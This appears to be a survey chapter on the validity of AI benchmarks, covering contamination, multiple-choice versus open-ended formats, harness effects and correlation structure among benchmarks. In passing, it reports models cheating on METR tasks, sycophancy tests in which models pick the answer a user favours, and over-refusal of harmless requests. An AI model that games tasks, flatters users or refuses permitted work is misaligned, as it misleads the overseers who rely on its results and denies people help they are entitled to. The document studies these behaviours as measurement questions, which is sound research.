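A date split can also fail because the evaluator has dated the wrong thing. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify contamination by which countermeasures it defeats. Four of their five types concern training data. (In the fifth, the model finds the answer during the test, for example by searching the web, so a recent publication date offers no protection.)

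| Type | What the training data contained | Can a date split prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item itself, perhaps reworded or translated | Yes, if the item first appeared after the cutoff |
| Derivative | The document from which someone wrote the item | Only if the document also appeared after the cutoff |
| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks the model to predict | Yes, if nobody knew the outcome at the cutoff |
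| Distributional | Many other items with the same pattern | No |

Angulo and colleagues distinguish direct from derivative contamination by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. Their example of a derivative leak is a private benchmark in clinical genomics whose items come from published case reports. An item written in 2026 from a 2021 report is newer than the cutoff of a model trained in 2025, but the model's training data may include the report. The model can then recall the link between a patient's symptoms and a gene without having seen the item. An evaluator who sorts items by when they were written would wrongly classify this one as newer than the model's training data.

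*Test of Time* avoids this mistake by dating each question by its source paper. But a theorem in a 2025 paper may closely resemble one published years earlier. The model would then have an advantage on questions from both before and after the cutoff.

Cutoffs are difficult to verify because developers report them and outsiders can't inspect the training data. Angulo and colleagues therefore let evaluators record "unknown" for temporal contamination. They had two outside coders examine how well 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports described their safeguards. Of these documents, 8% fully described a safeguard against temporal contamination, and another 8% mentioned one without enough detail. A document that gave a cutoff without relating it to the dates of the items was counted as only mentioning a safeguard.

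Distributional contamination is an artefact shared by items on both sides of the cutoff, because a model trained on thousands of contest problems with the same structure can apply a familiar template to either set. Whether this is a fault depends on the construct, since recognising standard problem types is part of being good at contests but isn't the same as reasoning about an unfamiliar problem. Angulo and colleagues recommend that evaluators change items in ways that shouldn't matter to the construct, such as renaming characters, altering numbers or adding irrelevant clauses, and report how much scores change.

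## Experiments that change the format and keep the question

In a format experiment, researchers keep the question and change only how they pose it or how they mark the answer. Renaming a character or altering a number doesn't count, because it produces a new item. Researchers usually compare a multiple-choice version with an open-ended one, in which the model writes its own answer. Every model answers the same questions both ways, so a gap between the scores can't come from one set of questions being harder, as it can when questions are split by date.

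### Analysing paired answers

Researchers can compare a model's scores in the two formats, or compare how the models rank in each. They can also count the items a model solved in both formats, in only one, or in neither. These counts can show changes that don't appear in the scores, as in this invented example of one model on two benchmarks with 200 items each.

| | Benchmark P | Benchmark Q |
|---|---|---|
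| Correct in both formats | 130 | 90 |
| Correct only with options | 30 | 70 |
| Correct only without options | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong in both formats | 40 | 0 |
| Score with options | 80% | 80% |
| Score without options | 65% | 65% |

The model scores 15 points lower on both benchmarks without the answer options. On P, the options help on 30 items and never hurt. On Q, the result changes with the format on 110 of the 200 items, so the correct answers in the two formats come largely from different questions. The gap is also less certain on Q, with a standard error of 5.1 points against 2.5 on P, because only items whose result changes contribute to the gap or its error, and Q has more of them.

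A model should lose some points without options, since it can no longer guess. Suppose it knows the answers to a share $c$ of the questions and picks at random among $k$ options on the rest. Its score is then $p = c + (1-c)/k$, and solving for $c$ gives the usual correction for guessing:

$$c = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

After correction for guessing, a score of 70% on questions with four options becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%. With ten options it becomes 67%. The correction never changes the order of models tested with the same number of options.

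The correction for guessing is only right if the model guesses at random among all the options. A model that can answer half the questions and rule out two of the four options on the rest will score 75%. The correction lowers this to 67%, which is still 17 points too high.

### Answering from the options alone

The correction also assumes that the options contain no clues to the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* by training a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They trained it on one part of each benchmark and tested it on another. The last column of the table shows their results after the correction for guessing.

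| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options instead of four, which makes a lucky guess much less likely. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options, and they were easier to tell apart from the right one. The trained model also reached 61% on the questions YourBench's software wrote to replicate MMLU. Eight models ranked in exactly the same order on YourBench's rebuilt subjects as on the original ones, so stronger clues in the options need not change a ranking.

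These figures measure how much the options reveal about the answer, not how many points ordinary models gain from them, because a model that can see the question may not use the clues. Without the special training, the same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

Chandak and colleagues tested how well multiple choice predicts a model's own answers by giving Qwen2.5-7B the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers software can check reliably. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which has the same form as the correction for guessing. It subtracts the share of agreement expected by chance from the share of items on which two methods agree, then divides by the largest possible improvement on chance. Agreement between ordinary multiple choice and the model's written answers was only 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the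 right option but gave a wrong answer when it had to write one.

They recommend answer matching instead, in which the tested model answers without seeing options and a second model compares that answer with the reference answer. Agreement reached 0.97 even when the second model was small, compared with 0.72 when a much larger model judged the answers without a reference.

Similar total scores don't show that two methods agree on individual problems. In another variant, the model saw each option separately and got credit only if it accepted the right one and rejected all the others. The score was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but π was only 0.43. With scores near 50%, that means the two methods disagreed on roughly 28% of the problems.

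Software can't check most answers in MMLU-Pro or in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, so people marked answers from four models by hand. Marks from recent language models matched the human marks about as well as the human marks matched each other, while multiple-choice results matched them much less. Few of the human markers could have solved the problems themselves, so they had to rely on the reference answer. If that answer is wrong, the human and automatic markers will make the same mistake. The comparison is limited to questions that have one definite answer without the options, which removed more than half of the questions and raised the share from science and technology subjects.

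### Recognising an answer and producing one

*LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) provides a real version of the table of counts. Its benchmark poses 1,080 questions in both formats about recordings that last from ten minutes to more than two hours. Language models mark the open-ended answers against a list of criteria for each question. For five proprietary models, Huang and colleagues counted an open-ended answer as a pass if it earned at least 80% of the credit and as a failure if it earned at most 20%. They excluded the roughly 39% of cases in between.

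| | Passed open-ended | Failed open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in multiple choice | 21% | 19% |
| Wrong in multiple choice | 6% | 15% |

Random guessing can't explain the upper right cell. The models failed 34% of the cases in open-ended form, but when given options they answered 56% of those cases correctly (19 of the 34 percentage points). Random guessing among four options would give 25%.

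For one question, the models had to identify when the first customer testimonial begins in a ten-minute recording. All five picked the correct time, 08:12, from four options, but none could give it without the options. Two quoted the right sentence but gave the wrong time for it. The models could apparently recognise a plausible time more easily than they could work one out. On questions about locating events, their open-ended scores were only about half their multiple-choice scores. On counting questions, their scores were low in both formats.

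Answer options can also mislead models. On one question that asked for a summary, all five models wrote the right answer in their own words, but four of them chose a wrong, more dramatic option when the question was multiple choice.

GPT-5.4 answered 40.9% of the multiple-choice questions without hearing any audio, although the developers had tried to remove questions that a model could guess from the text. Some of the successes in the table may therefore come from ruling out options that look implausible. Many of the open-ended criteria also require a timestamp for a supporting detail, which the multiple-choice version does not require, so some of the 19% may be failures to meet these extra demands.

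The models' ranking also changes. Gemini 3 Flash moves from fourth of five in multiple choice to first in the open-ended format, while the other four stay in the same order relative to each other.

### When the gap depends on the model

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a similar experiment that includes tests of safety. Five models answered 220 questions with and without answer options, once directly and once through a harness, for a total of 4,400 answers. The harness sent the full question in three separate calls and combined the answers in a fourth. It barely changed the average score within either format, so the table combines the direct and harness results. Higher scores are better on every benchmark.

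| Benchmark | Questions | With options | Open-ended | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |

On MMLU, every model scored 7 to 11 points higher with answer options than without them. Correcting for guessing lowers the multiple-choice average to 80.5%, so blind guessing could account for about 5 points of the 9.2-point average gap. Gringras inspected 32 answers that were right with options and wrong without them, and found that some models had asked for missing information. Three of the 50 questions contained wording that made sense only with options, and removing them reduced the gap in the direct condition from 8.8 points to 6.0. Guessing and badly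 converted questions could explain most of the difference on MMLU.

Neither would explain why removing the options raised scores on the safety tests. In the sycophancy questions, the user has made their opinion clear, and a model fails if it picks the answer the user would like. The size of the change varied greatly between models.

| Model | Sycophancy score with options | Open-ended | Change in points |
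|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 |

GPT-5.2 leads Opus by 15 points with answer options and trails it by 15 points without them. This 30-point swing has a standard error of about 8 to 11 points even if we ignore the pairing of the questions, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Mistral and DeepSeek also swap order, so two of the ten pairs of models are reversed, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.6.

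Gringras suggests that models may be more likely to give the agreeable answer when it is listed as an option, but the experiment didn't test this. The marking also differed, with software recording the chosen option in the multiple-choice tests and Gemini 3 Flash judging the open-ended answers. A lenient judge would raise the open-ended scores even if the models behaved the same way in both formats.

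Uniform leniency alone can't explain the results, though. Suppose each model behaves the same way in both formats, and the judge wrongly passes some share of that model's bad answers. To produce the observed changes, that share would have to be 7% for GPT-5.2, 17% for Llama 4 and 57% for Opus. Leniency could vary this much if, for example, the judge tended to pass answers that are qualified the way Opus qualifies its statements.

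The checks on the judge are too limited to rule this out. Another language model reviewed 30 of the open-ended BBQ answers and found no lenient verdicts, but BBQ is a different test with its own marking instructions. The questions about AI serve as a control because Gemini 3 Flash judged those answers too. Their average barely changed, but with only ten questions, the confidence interval runs from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 15. GPT-5.2 also re-marked 200 answers and agreed with 90% of the original marks, but those answers came from another part of the study. Gringras acknowledges that people who don't know which model wrote each answer should re-mark the open-ended responses.

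The Opus results also warrant caution because an earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions and Opus 4.6 helped build the evaluation software. Any resulting advantage or disadvantage could be present in both formats.

### Can one number summarise the models?

The experiment on formats grew out of a larger study in which Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and through three harnesses, and analysed 60,112 answers. He then calculated a generalizability coefficient for the models' combined safety scores. This coefficient measures reliability from 0 to 1, like those Hardy and colleagues estimated for AI agents. A coefficient of 1 means the models would keep the same relative standing on a new selection of similar benchmarks and harnesses, while 0 means the old scores would be no help in predicting the new ones.

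The estimate is 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. The low estimate doesn't prove that safety scores don't generalise, because the interval also includes values that most testers would consider good. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58, with almost the same interval. Gringras concludes only that the data don't support using one combined score to decide whether to release a model.

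About 59% of the random variation comes from models doing well on one benchmark and badly on another. This isn't necessarily a measurement problem, because there is no strong reason why a model that avoids social stereotypes should also resist flattery or refuse the right requests. A low coefficient may mean that "safety" is a formative construct, made up of separate properties, and that averaging them hides differences an evaluator would want to know about.

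### A ranking that survived

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found a large gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores but no change in the order of models. They tested six chatbots with web search on questions about that day's BBC News articles in six languages. On 6 April 2026 they asked the questions both with five options and without any. Average accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which of three language models graded the answers. Correcting for guessing lowers the multiple-choice average only to 83.6%, so about 13 points of the gap remain.

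The losses ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini. All three markers ranked the chatbots in the same order as the multiple-choice test did, and all three agreed on 805 of 850 answers. One marker's preference for certain models is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

The weakest model lost the most and the strongest ones lost relatively little, which widens the gaps between models and helps preserve their order. Multiple-choice accuracy in the main two-week test also ranged widely, from 69% for GPT-4o mini to almost 96% for Gemini 3 Flash, so several pairs were never likely to swap. But the top three were within two points of each other, and a score of 90% on 150 questions has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the identical order at the top probably needed some luck. Gemini 3 Pro also answered only 100 questions in four of the languages, which makes its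 position harder to interpret.

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and the reference answers and then took the test, which may have skewed the results in both formats. Suzgun and colleagues therefore warn against relying on its small lead over Grok 4.

Chandak and colleagues found less stable rankings when they compared 17 models on questions that can be answered without options. Some models from proprietary families, including GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up when they had to write their own answers. On MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably. The order barely depended on which of three language models graded the answers. Rankings may have been more stable in the news study because the chatbots' success depended mainly on finding the right article, which both formats require. The 17 models also form 136 pairs, compared with 15 for the six in the news study,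 so close competitors had many more chances to swap places.

### Harnesses and scoring rules are formats too

Scores can also change when researchers keep the options but present them differently, which should not matter to someone who knows the answer. Gringras cites earlier work in which reordering the options changed accuracy by 13% to 75%. *Unexplored Flaws in Multiple-Choice VQA Evaluations* (2025) found that scores on questions about images also depend on the options' labels and the separators between them.

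The rule for extracting an answer from a model's response can change its score substantially. Llama 4 often reasons at length and mentions several options before it settles on one. When Gringras rescored the same responses to one version of the BBQ test, taking the last option named as the answer instead of the first, the score rose from 76.7% to 93.0%.

A harness can also change the format without the evaluator noticing. In the main study's map-reduce harness, the model splits a question into parts, answers each in a separate call and combines the results. The splitting step usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the calls that answered the parts received something closer to an open-ended question. Average safety scores were 7.3 points lower than when the model was asked directly.

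Gringras put the missing options back into every call for 200 questions to test whether their absence had caused the loss. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 40% to 66% for DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.2, and none of it for Llama 4. The restored version also told the model to consider the options, so that instruction may explain some of the recovery. On sycophancy, the same harness changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8.

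On the most recent benchmarks, the harness can determine whether a test looks solved. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments that people can complete without special training. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models, but a company that plans to use those features may reasonably care more about the higher one.

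The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR doesn't regard these estimates as robust, and its tasks are too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. More testing wouldn't settle which scoring rule to use, because evaluators first have to decide whether a cheated task shows the ability they want to measure.

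### Is a format gap an error?

Chandak and colleagues regard the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores as a flaw in multiple choice. People mostly ask language models to produce answers without giving them four candidates, one of which is guaranteed to be right. If a benchmark is meant to measure what a model can produce, points that the model can earn only with options aren't evidence of that ability.

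The opposite view is that recognising an answer and producing one are both real abilities. A doctor may want to know which of four diagnoses best fits a patient, and an AI agent often has to choose from a fixed list of tools. Removing the options would make a test of such choices less realistic. Gringras doesn't claim that either format better measures real-world performance.

Research on human tests gives some support to the idea that format matters little for comparisons. In *Construct Equivalence of Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Items* (2003), Michael Rodriguez combined 56 correlations from 29 studies in which people took tests in both formats. He corrected the correlations for measurement error to estimate how closely results would agree if the tests were perfectly reliable. The correlations varied widely, but they averaged close to 1 when both formats used the same questions.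 The average was lower when the questions differed, especially when the written test consisted of essays. Removing the options seems to make a test harder for people without much changing who does best.

A correlation near 1 supports using either format to rank people, but it doesn't show that someone who scores 80% with answer options can answer 80% of the questions without them.

Rodriguez's result may not carry over to AI models either. Most people learn a subject in similar ways, whereas developers can train one model heavily on multiple-choice questions and another on open conversation. Scores in the two formats correlate at 0.71 across the five models in the sycophancy test, but this is a weak counterexample because the sample is very small and the test doesn't measure knowledge. The changed rankings on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond are harder to reconcile with Rodriguez's result, since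 those benchmarks do test knowledge and the wording of the questions stays the same.

Whether a particular gap is an error depends on its cause and on the claim the score is meant to support. If a model loses points because an open-ended question still refers to options that have been removed, the error is in the open-ended test. Points that a model gains only because the wrong options look odd are an error in the multiple-choice test, unless the claim is merely that the model passes such tests. However, the model that can pick 08:12 from a list but can't say when the testimonial begins lacks something that most people would include in understanding a recording, and a benchmark that claims to measure that understanding should count the failure.

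## Correlations among benchmarks that share a concept or a method

Scores on two benchmarks can correlate because the benchmarks share a method, for example when the same language model marks the answers to both. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to find out how much of the agreement between tests comes from the trait they measure and how much from the method. Researchers measure several traits, each with several methods, and arrange the correlations between all the scores in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

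### Two traits and two methods

Suppose we test many AI models on mathematics and reading. Each subject has one multiple-choice benchmark and one with written answers graded by a language model. Each of the four benchmarks has two splits. In this table of invented correlations, the diagonal cells compare the two splits of one benchmark, and the other cells compare splits of different benchmarks.

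| | Maths, multiple choice | Reading, multiple choice | Maths, written | Reading, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, multiple choice | 0.80 | | | |
| Reading, multiple choice | 0.30 | 0.80 | | |
| Maths, written | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.80 | |
| Reading, written | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) use three criteria from Campbell and Fiske. The first concerns convergent validity: scores for the same trait should correlate strongly even when the methods differ, and here the correlation is 0.70. The other two concern discriminant validity. Those same-trait scores should correlate more strongly than scores for different traits, and a shared method should not make different traits look much more alike than we would expect. In the table, the correlation between mathematics and reading rises only from 0.20 to 0.30 when they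 share a method, so the benchmarks do well on all three criteria.

If the 0.70s and the 0.30s are swapped, the two multiple-choice benchmarks correlate at 0.70 although one tests mathematics and the other reading, while the two mathematics benchmarks correlate at only 0.30. The scores then mostly reflect how well a model handles the format. The diagonal, which shows the correlation between splits of the same benchmark, is still 0.80, so a developer who compares only those splits can't tell the two cases apart.

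We can see why by dividing the variance of each score into independent parts. Let $g$ be the share that comes from a general influence on all the benchmarks, $t$ the share from the trait and $u$ the share from the method, with noise making up the rest. The expected correlations are then as follows.

| What two splits have in common | Correlation | Value in the first example |
|---|---|---|
| Trait and method | $g+t+u$ | 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.8 |
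| Trait only | $g+t$ | 0.7 |
| Method only | $g+u$ | 0.3 |
| Neither | $g$ | 0.2 |

Comparing the splits of one benchmark gives only the sum in the first row. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues point out in *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) that reporting a single score on a leaderboard implicitly assumes that the method contributes almost nothing to that score.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

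Existing AI benchmarks were not designed to fill such a table, so Desai and colleagues collected 56 of them and labelled each with a concept, based mainly on how its developers or an earlier survey had described it. Seventeen benchmarks cover four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation), and 39 cover seven safety concepts, such as bias, privacy and the refusal of harmful requests. The researchers tested 53 models on up to 1,000 items from each benchmark.

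They then dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model was hardly better than the median one. On the other four, three models ranked in a different order than in HELM, an established evaluation suite that includes the same benchmarks. One of these was bAbI, where the instructions called for a single word but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed a two-word answer. Forty-seven models got all 52 wrong. Catching this was useful, but comparing three models is a weak check, since a random ranking would match HELM's order one time in six.

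For the remaining 48 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations, which compare the models' ranks instead of their scores. Benchmarks of the same capability agreed fairly well, and their average correlation was 0.29 higher than for benchmarks of the same safety concept. But benchmarks of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, agreed about as well. Excluding summarisation, which was distinct from the other capabilities, the average correlations within and between capabilities differed by zero to two decimal places.

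In a second analysis, Desai and colleagues used individual answers from the 37 benchmarks that mark each item right or wrong. For every pair of benchmarks, they fitted Rasch's model twice, first giving each AI model one ability for both benchmarks and then a separate ability for each. They hid 20% of the answers and tested which version predicted them better. They measured this by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. If two benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should raise the AUC.

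| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Modeling separate abilities improved predictions less for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks. This may be partly because "reasoning" here covers tasks as different as school mathematics, law-school puzzles and matching database records. The small gains are also weaker evidence for a single ability than they seem, because many answers can be predicted from item difficulty alone, so accounting for a real difference in abilities might add little.

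Over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, appears to be the clearest success. Developers created these benchmarks because a model can get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything. Models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42. However, a single readiness to refuse would also produce a negative correlation, and the version with one shared ability can't represent two scores that move in opposite directions. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks for this reason, but they don't mention doing so for over-refusal. The gain of 0.062 may therefore partly reflect one tendency that raises scores on one kind of benchmark and lowers them on the other.

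Desai and colleagues don't treat weak agreement among safety benchmarks as proof of poor construction. Developers may mean different things by "bias", or bias may be a formative construct, one defined by combining separate measures, as the Apgar score adds up five signs of a newborn's health.

### Does format matter more than concept?

Desai and colleagues tried to predict the correlation between each pair of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. They first distinguished three formats: multiple choice, free answers that software compares with a reference, and free answers that a language model judges. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they distinguished only between judged answers and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient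 fell to −0.058, so sharing a concept no longer predicted a higher correlation.

These figures don't establish that format matters more, because the formats and concepts in the sample largely coincide. According to the paper's list of benchmarks, language models judge the answers in nine of the ten refusal benchmarks and in none of the reasoning or comprehension ones. We would therefore expect a large format coefficient if safety tests simply resemble one another and capability tests do too. Only nine pairs share a concept but differ in whether a language model judges the answers, and all nine include SGBench-mcq. The disappearance of the concept effect therefore depends heavily on that one benchmark.

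SGBench-mcq tests refusal with multiple-choice questions, and it ranks models similarly to other multiple-choice benchmarks. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with scores on questions from the American law-school admission test. Choosing the safer of two answers is also a different task from turning down a harmful request, so SGBench-mcq may measure something other than refusal. However, separate abilities for SGBench-mcq and the law-school questions predict individual answers noticeably better than a single shared ability does.

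Desai and colleagues also checked whether one judge's preferences could explain the similarity of the judged benchmarks. They had a second language model re-mark four of them. No result moved by more than 0.06, and the gap between the format and concept coefficients stayed at 0.58. One judge's preferences are therefore unlikely to explain the similarity, although the two judges could share a preference, and the other judged benchmarks were not re-marked.

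The bias benchmarks allow a better comparison because several test both gender and racial bias. If the scores reflect the kind of bias, the gender scores from two benchmarks should agree more closely than the gender and race scores from one benchmark. Desai and colleagues instead found that correlations between scores for different kinds of bias on the same benchmark were, on average, 0.72 higher than correlations between scores for the same kind of bias on different benchmarks. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the correlations across benchmarks can average at most 0.28.

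A developer who split one of these benchmarks into gender items and race items might report that its rankings hold across both. The other benchmarks' results suggest that this stability comes largely from the benchmark's design: its task, wording and scoring formula. It might also come from a consistent tendency to treat people fairly that only this design measures.

### A bias score that rises with ability

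Desai and colleagues also tested whether two bias benchmarks fit better under another label. BBQ, one of the safety tests in Gringras's format experiment, consists of questions about short social situations. In one example, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The text gives no answer, so the correct option is that we can't tell. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype or just reasoning badly.

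On average, BBQ's accuracy score correlated 0.15 more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). The second benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, asks models to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 and measures the gap between groups. Its correlations with knowledge benchmarks were 0.14 stronger than those with other bias benchmarks, but negative. A plausible explanation is that models that know more about existing inequality reproduce it in their predictions. As a control, Desai and colleagues ran the same test on an over-refusal benchmark, which clearly correlated most strongly with benchmarks that share its label.

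This matters in practice because BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark in the launch reports for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A rising score could mean that newer models are less biased or only that they are better at reading comprehension. The evidence that BBQ measures *reasoning* is weaker. The other bias benchmarks correlate poorly with one another, so BBQ could stand out from them without correlating very strongly with reasoning. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks also rank models similarly, so BBQ accuracy could be tracking general ability instead.

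### The factor behind nearly every score

Among children aged 6 to 16, shoe size correlates with arithmetic and reading scores because all three rise with age. Ranking the children by any one of these measures would therefore give a fairly similar order. Similarly, larger AI models with more training tend to do better on almost everything, so nearly all capability benchmarks correlate with one another. Statisticians call the shared component a general factor. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove it, and suggest that future work subtract it from every benchmark before comparing what remains.

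In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. He used 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a varied collection that includes logic puzzles, sarcasm detection and film recommendations. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64. He also describes two earlier studies with averages of 0.56 and 0.73. In the second, Ilić and Gignac found one factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance in scores and named it "Artificial General Ability" after the general factor in human intelligence tests.

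Size explains some of this agreement. If two tasks have nothing in common except that both depend on size, their correlation should equal the product of their correlations with size:

$$r_{12}=r_{1,\text{size}}\times r_{2,\text{size}}$$

In Kearns's data, a curve based on the number of parameters explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in a task's scores. Size alone would make two tasks at the top of that range correlate at about 0.52, and most pairs at less, which is too low to explain the average correlation of 0.64. When Kearns removed the fitted effect of size from every task, the average fell to 0.48. Much of the general factor therefore has other causes, which may include the amount and quality of training data, later fine-tuning, or a common test format. All 19 tasks were multiple-choice, and the same software took the option to which the model gave the highest probability as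 its answer.

### Separating size from capability

Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model" that includes size as one cause of a model's capabilities. In simplified notation, it has two steps:

$$b_{im}=\sum_k \lambda_{ik} f_{km}+e_{im}, \qquad f_{km}=w_k\log n_m+r_{km}$$

Here $b_{im}$ is the score of AI model $m$ on task $i$, corrected for guessing and for the S-shaped relation between size and accuracy. The first equation is the usual factor model, but with several capabilities $f_{km}$ instead of one. The second makes each capability depend on the number of parameters $n_m$, plus a remainder $r_{km}$ that size doesn't explain, so two models of the same size can differ in capability.

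An ordinary factor model of the uncorrected scores produced one dominant factor, which was related to size and accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets them as simple counting and parsing, common-sense judgement, and keeping track of several steps. He concludes that ignoring size produced the illusion of a dominant factor.

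His own comparison casts doubt on this conclusion. When he fitted the corrected scores without the size term, the factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly as before. The correction to the scores, not the inclusion of size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Adding size did improve two standard measures that weigh a model's fit against its complexity, which suggests that size is informative about capabilities but doesn't show that the general factor is only size.

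Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict results on a task he had left out. The structured model's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method that also estimates capabilities from benchmark scores and 3.56 for size alone. The large improvement over size alone is good evidence that the estimated capabilities reflect more than size. The advantage over the rival method could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single task about sequences of events.

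### Benchmark, contributor and deployment

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied the same leaderboard but used all six of its benchmarks. They compared six theories of how answers to different items are related, and preferred one in which each answer depends on a general factor and another specific to the benchmark. The general factor kept appearing when they resampled the items, and they describe it as real and stable.

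The benchmark labels were less informative. When Hardy and colleagues randomly reassigned items to benchmarks, the more flexible theories still fitted the data well. Some items also remained correlated after the analysis accounted for both kinds of factor. The benchmark an item belongs to therefore only partly explains which other items it correlates with.

They also divided the variance in the leaderboard's scores by source. "Contributor" is who submitted a model, and "deployment" is how its developers tuned or adapted it, for example for chat. The table combines the smaller interaction terms.

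| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment | 1.9% |
| Combinations of contributor, architecture and deployment | 12.5% |
| Combinations that include the benchmark | 14.8% |
| Everything else | 15.0% |

The largest share of the variance reflects how hard each benchmark is, which corresponds to $b_k$ in $s_{mk}=a_m+b_k+c_{mk}$ and doesn't affect the ranking. Contributors account for about 15% of the rest, more than architecture and deployment combined. This share can reflect differences in their training data, tuning methods and documentation, which the leaderboard mostly doesn't record, rather than an effect of submitting a model. Models from one contributor are therefore likely to have similar strengths, so a correlation across 4,000 submissions provides much less evidence than 4,000 independent models would.

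The combinations that include the benchmark correspond to $c_{mk}$ because they represent advantages on particular benchmarks. Deployment affects scores more in combination with the benchmark (4.9%) than on its own (1.9%), so a given way of tuning a model tends to help on some benchmarks more than others.

The same pattern appeared when Hardy and colleagues separated the general factor from the specific ones. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units on their ability scale and the factor specific to MMLU-Pro by 0.52, but changed the other five specific factors by at most 0.13. The use of a chat template, which indicates tuning to follow instructions, was associated with an increase of 1.82 in the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions. It was also associated with a less consistent decrease of 1.03 in the factor specific to MuSR, a test of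 reasoning about stories. This evidence is observational, but it suggests that IFEval measures something that size alone doesn't provide.

Ranking the models by the general factor instead of their leaderboard average preserved most of the order (Spearman correlation 0.86), but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

### What agreement between splits proves

If all benchmarks correlate, a high correlation between two splits is informative only when compared with correlations between other benchmarks. The next table adds a third case to the two invented ones from the start of this section. In the third case, the general influence accounts for 70% of the variance, and the trait and the method account for 5% each.

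| What two splits have in common | Trait dominates | Method dominates | General factor dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait and method | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Trait only | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Method only | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

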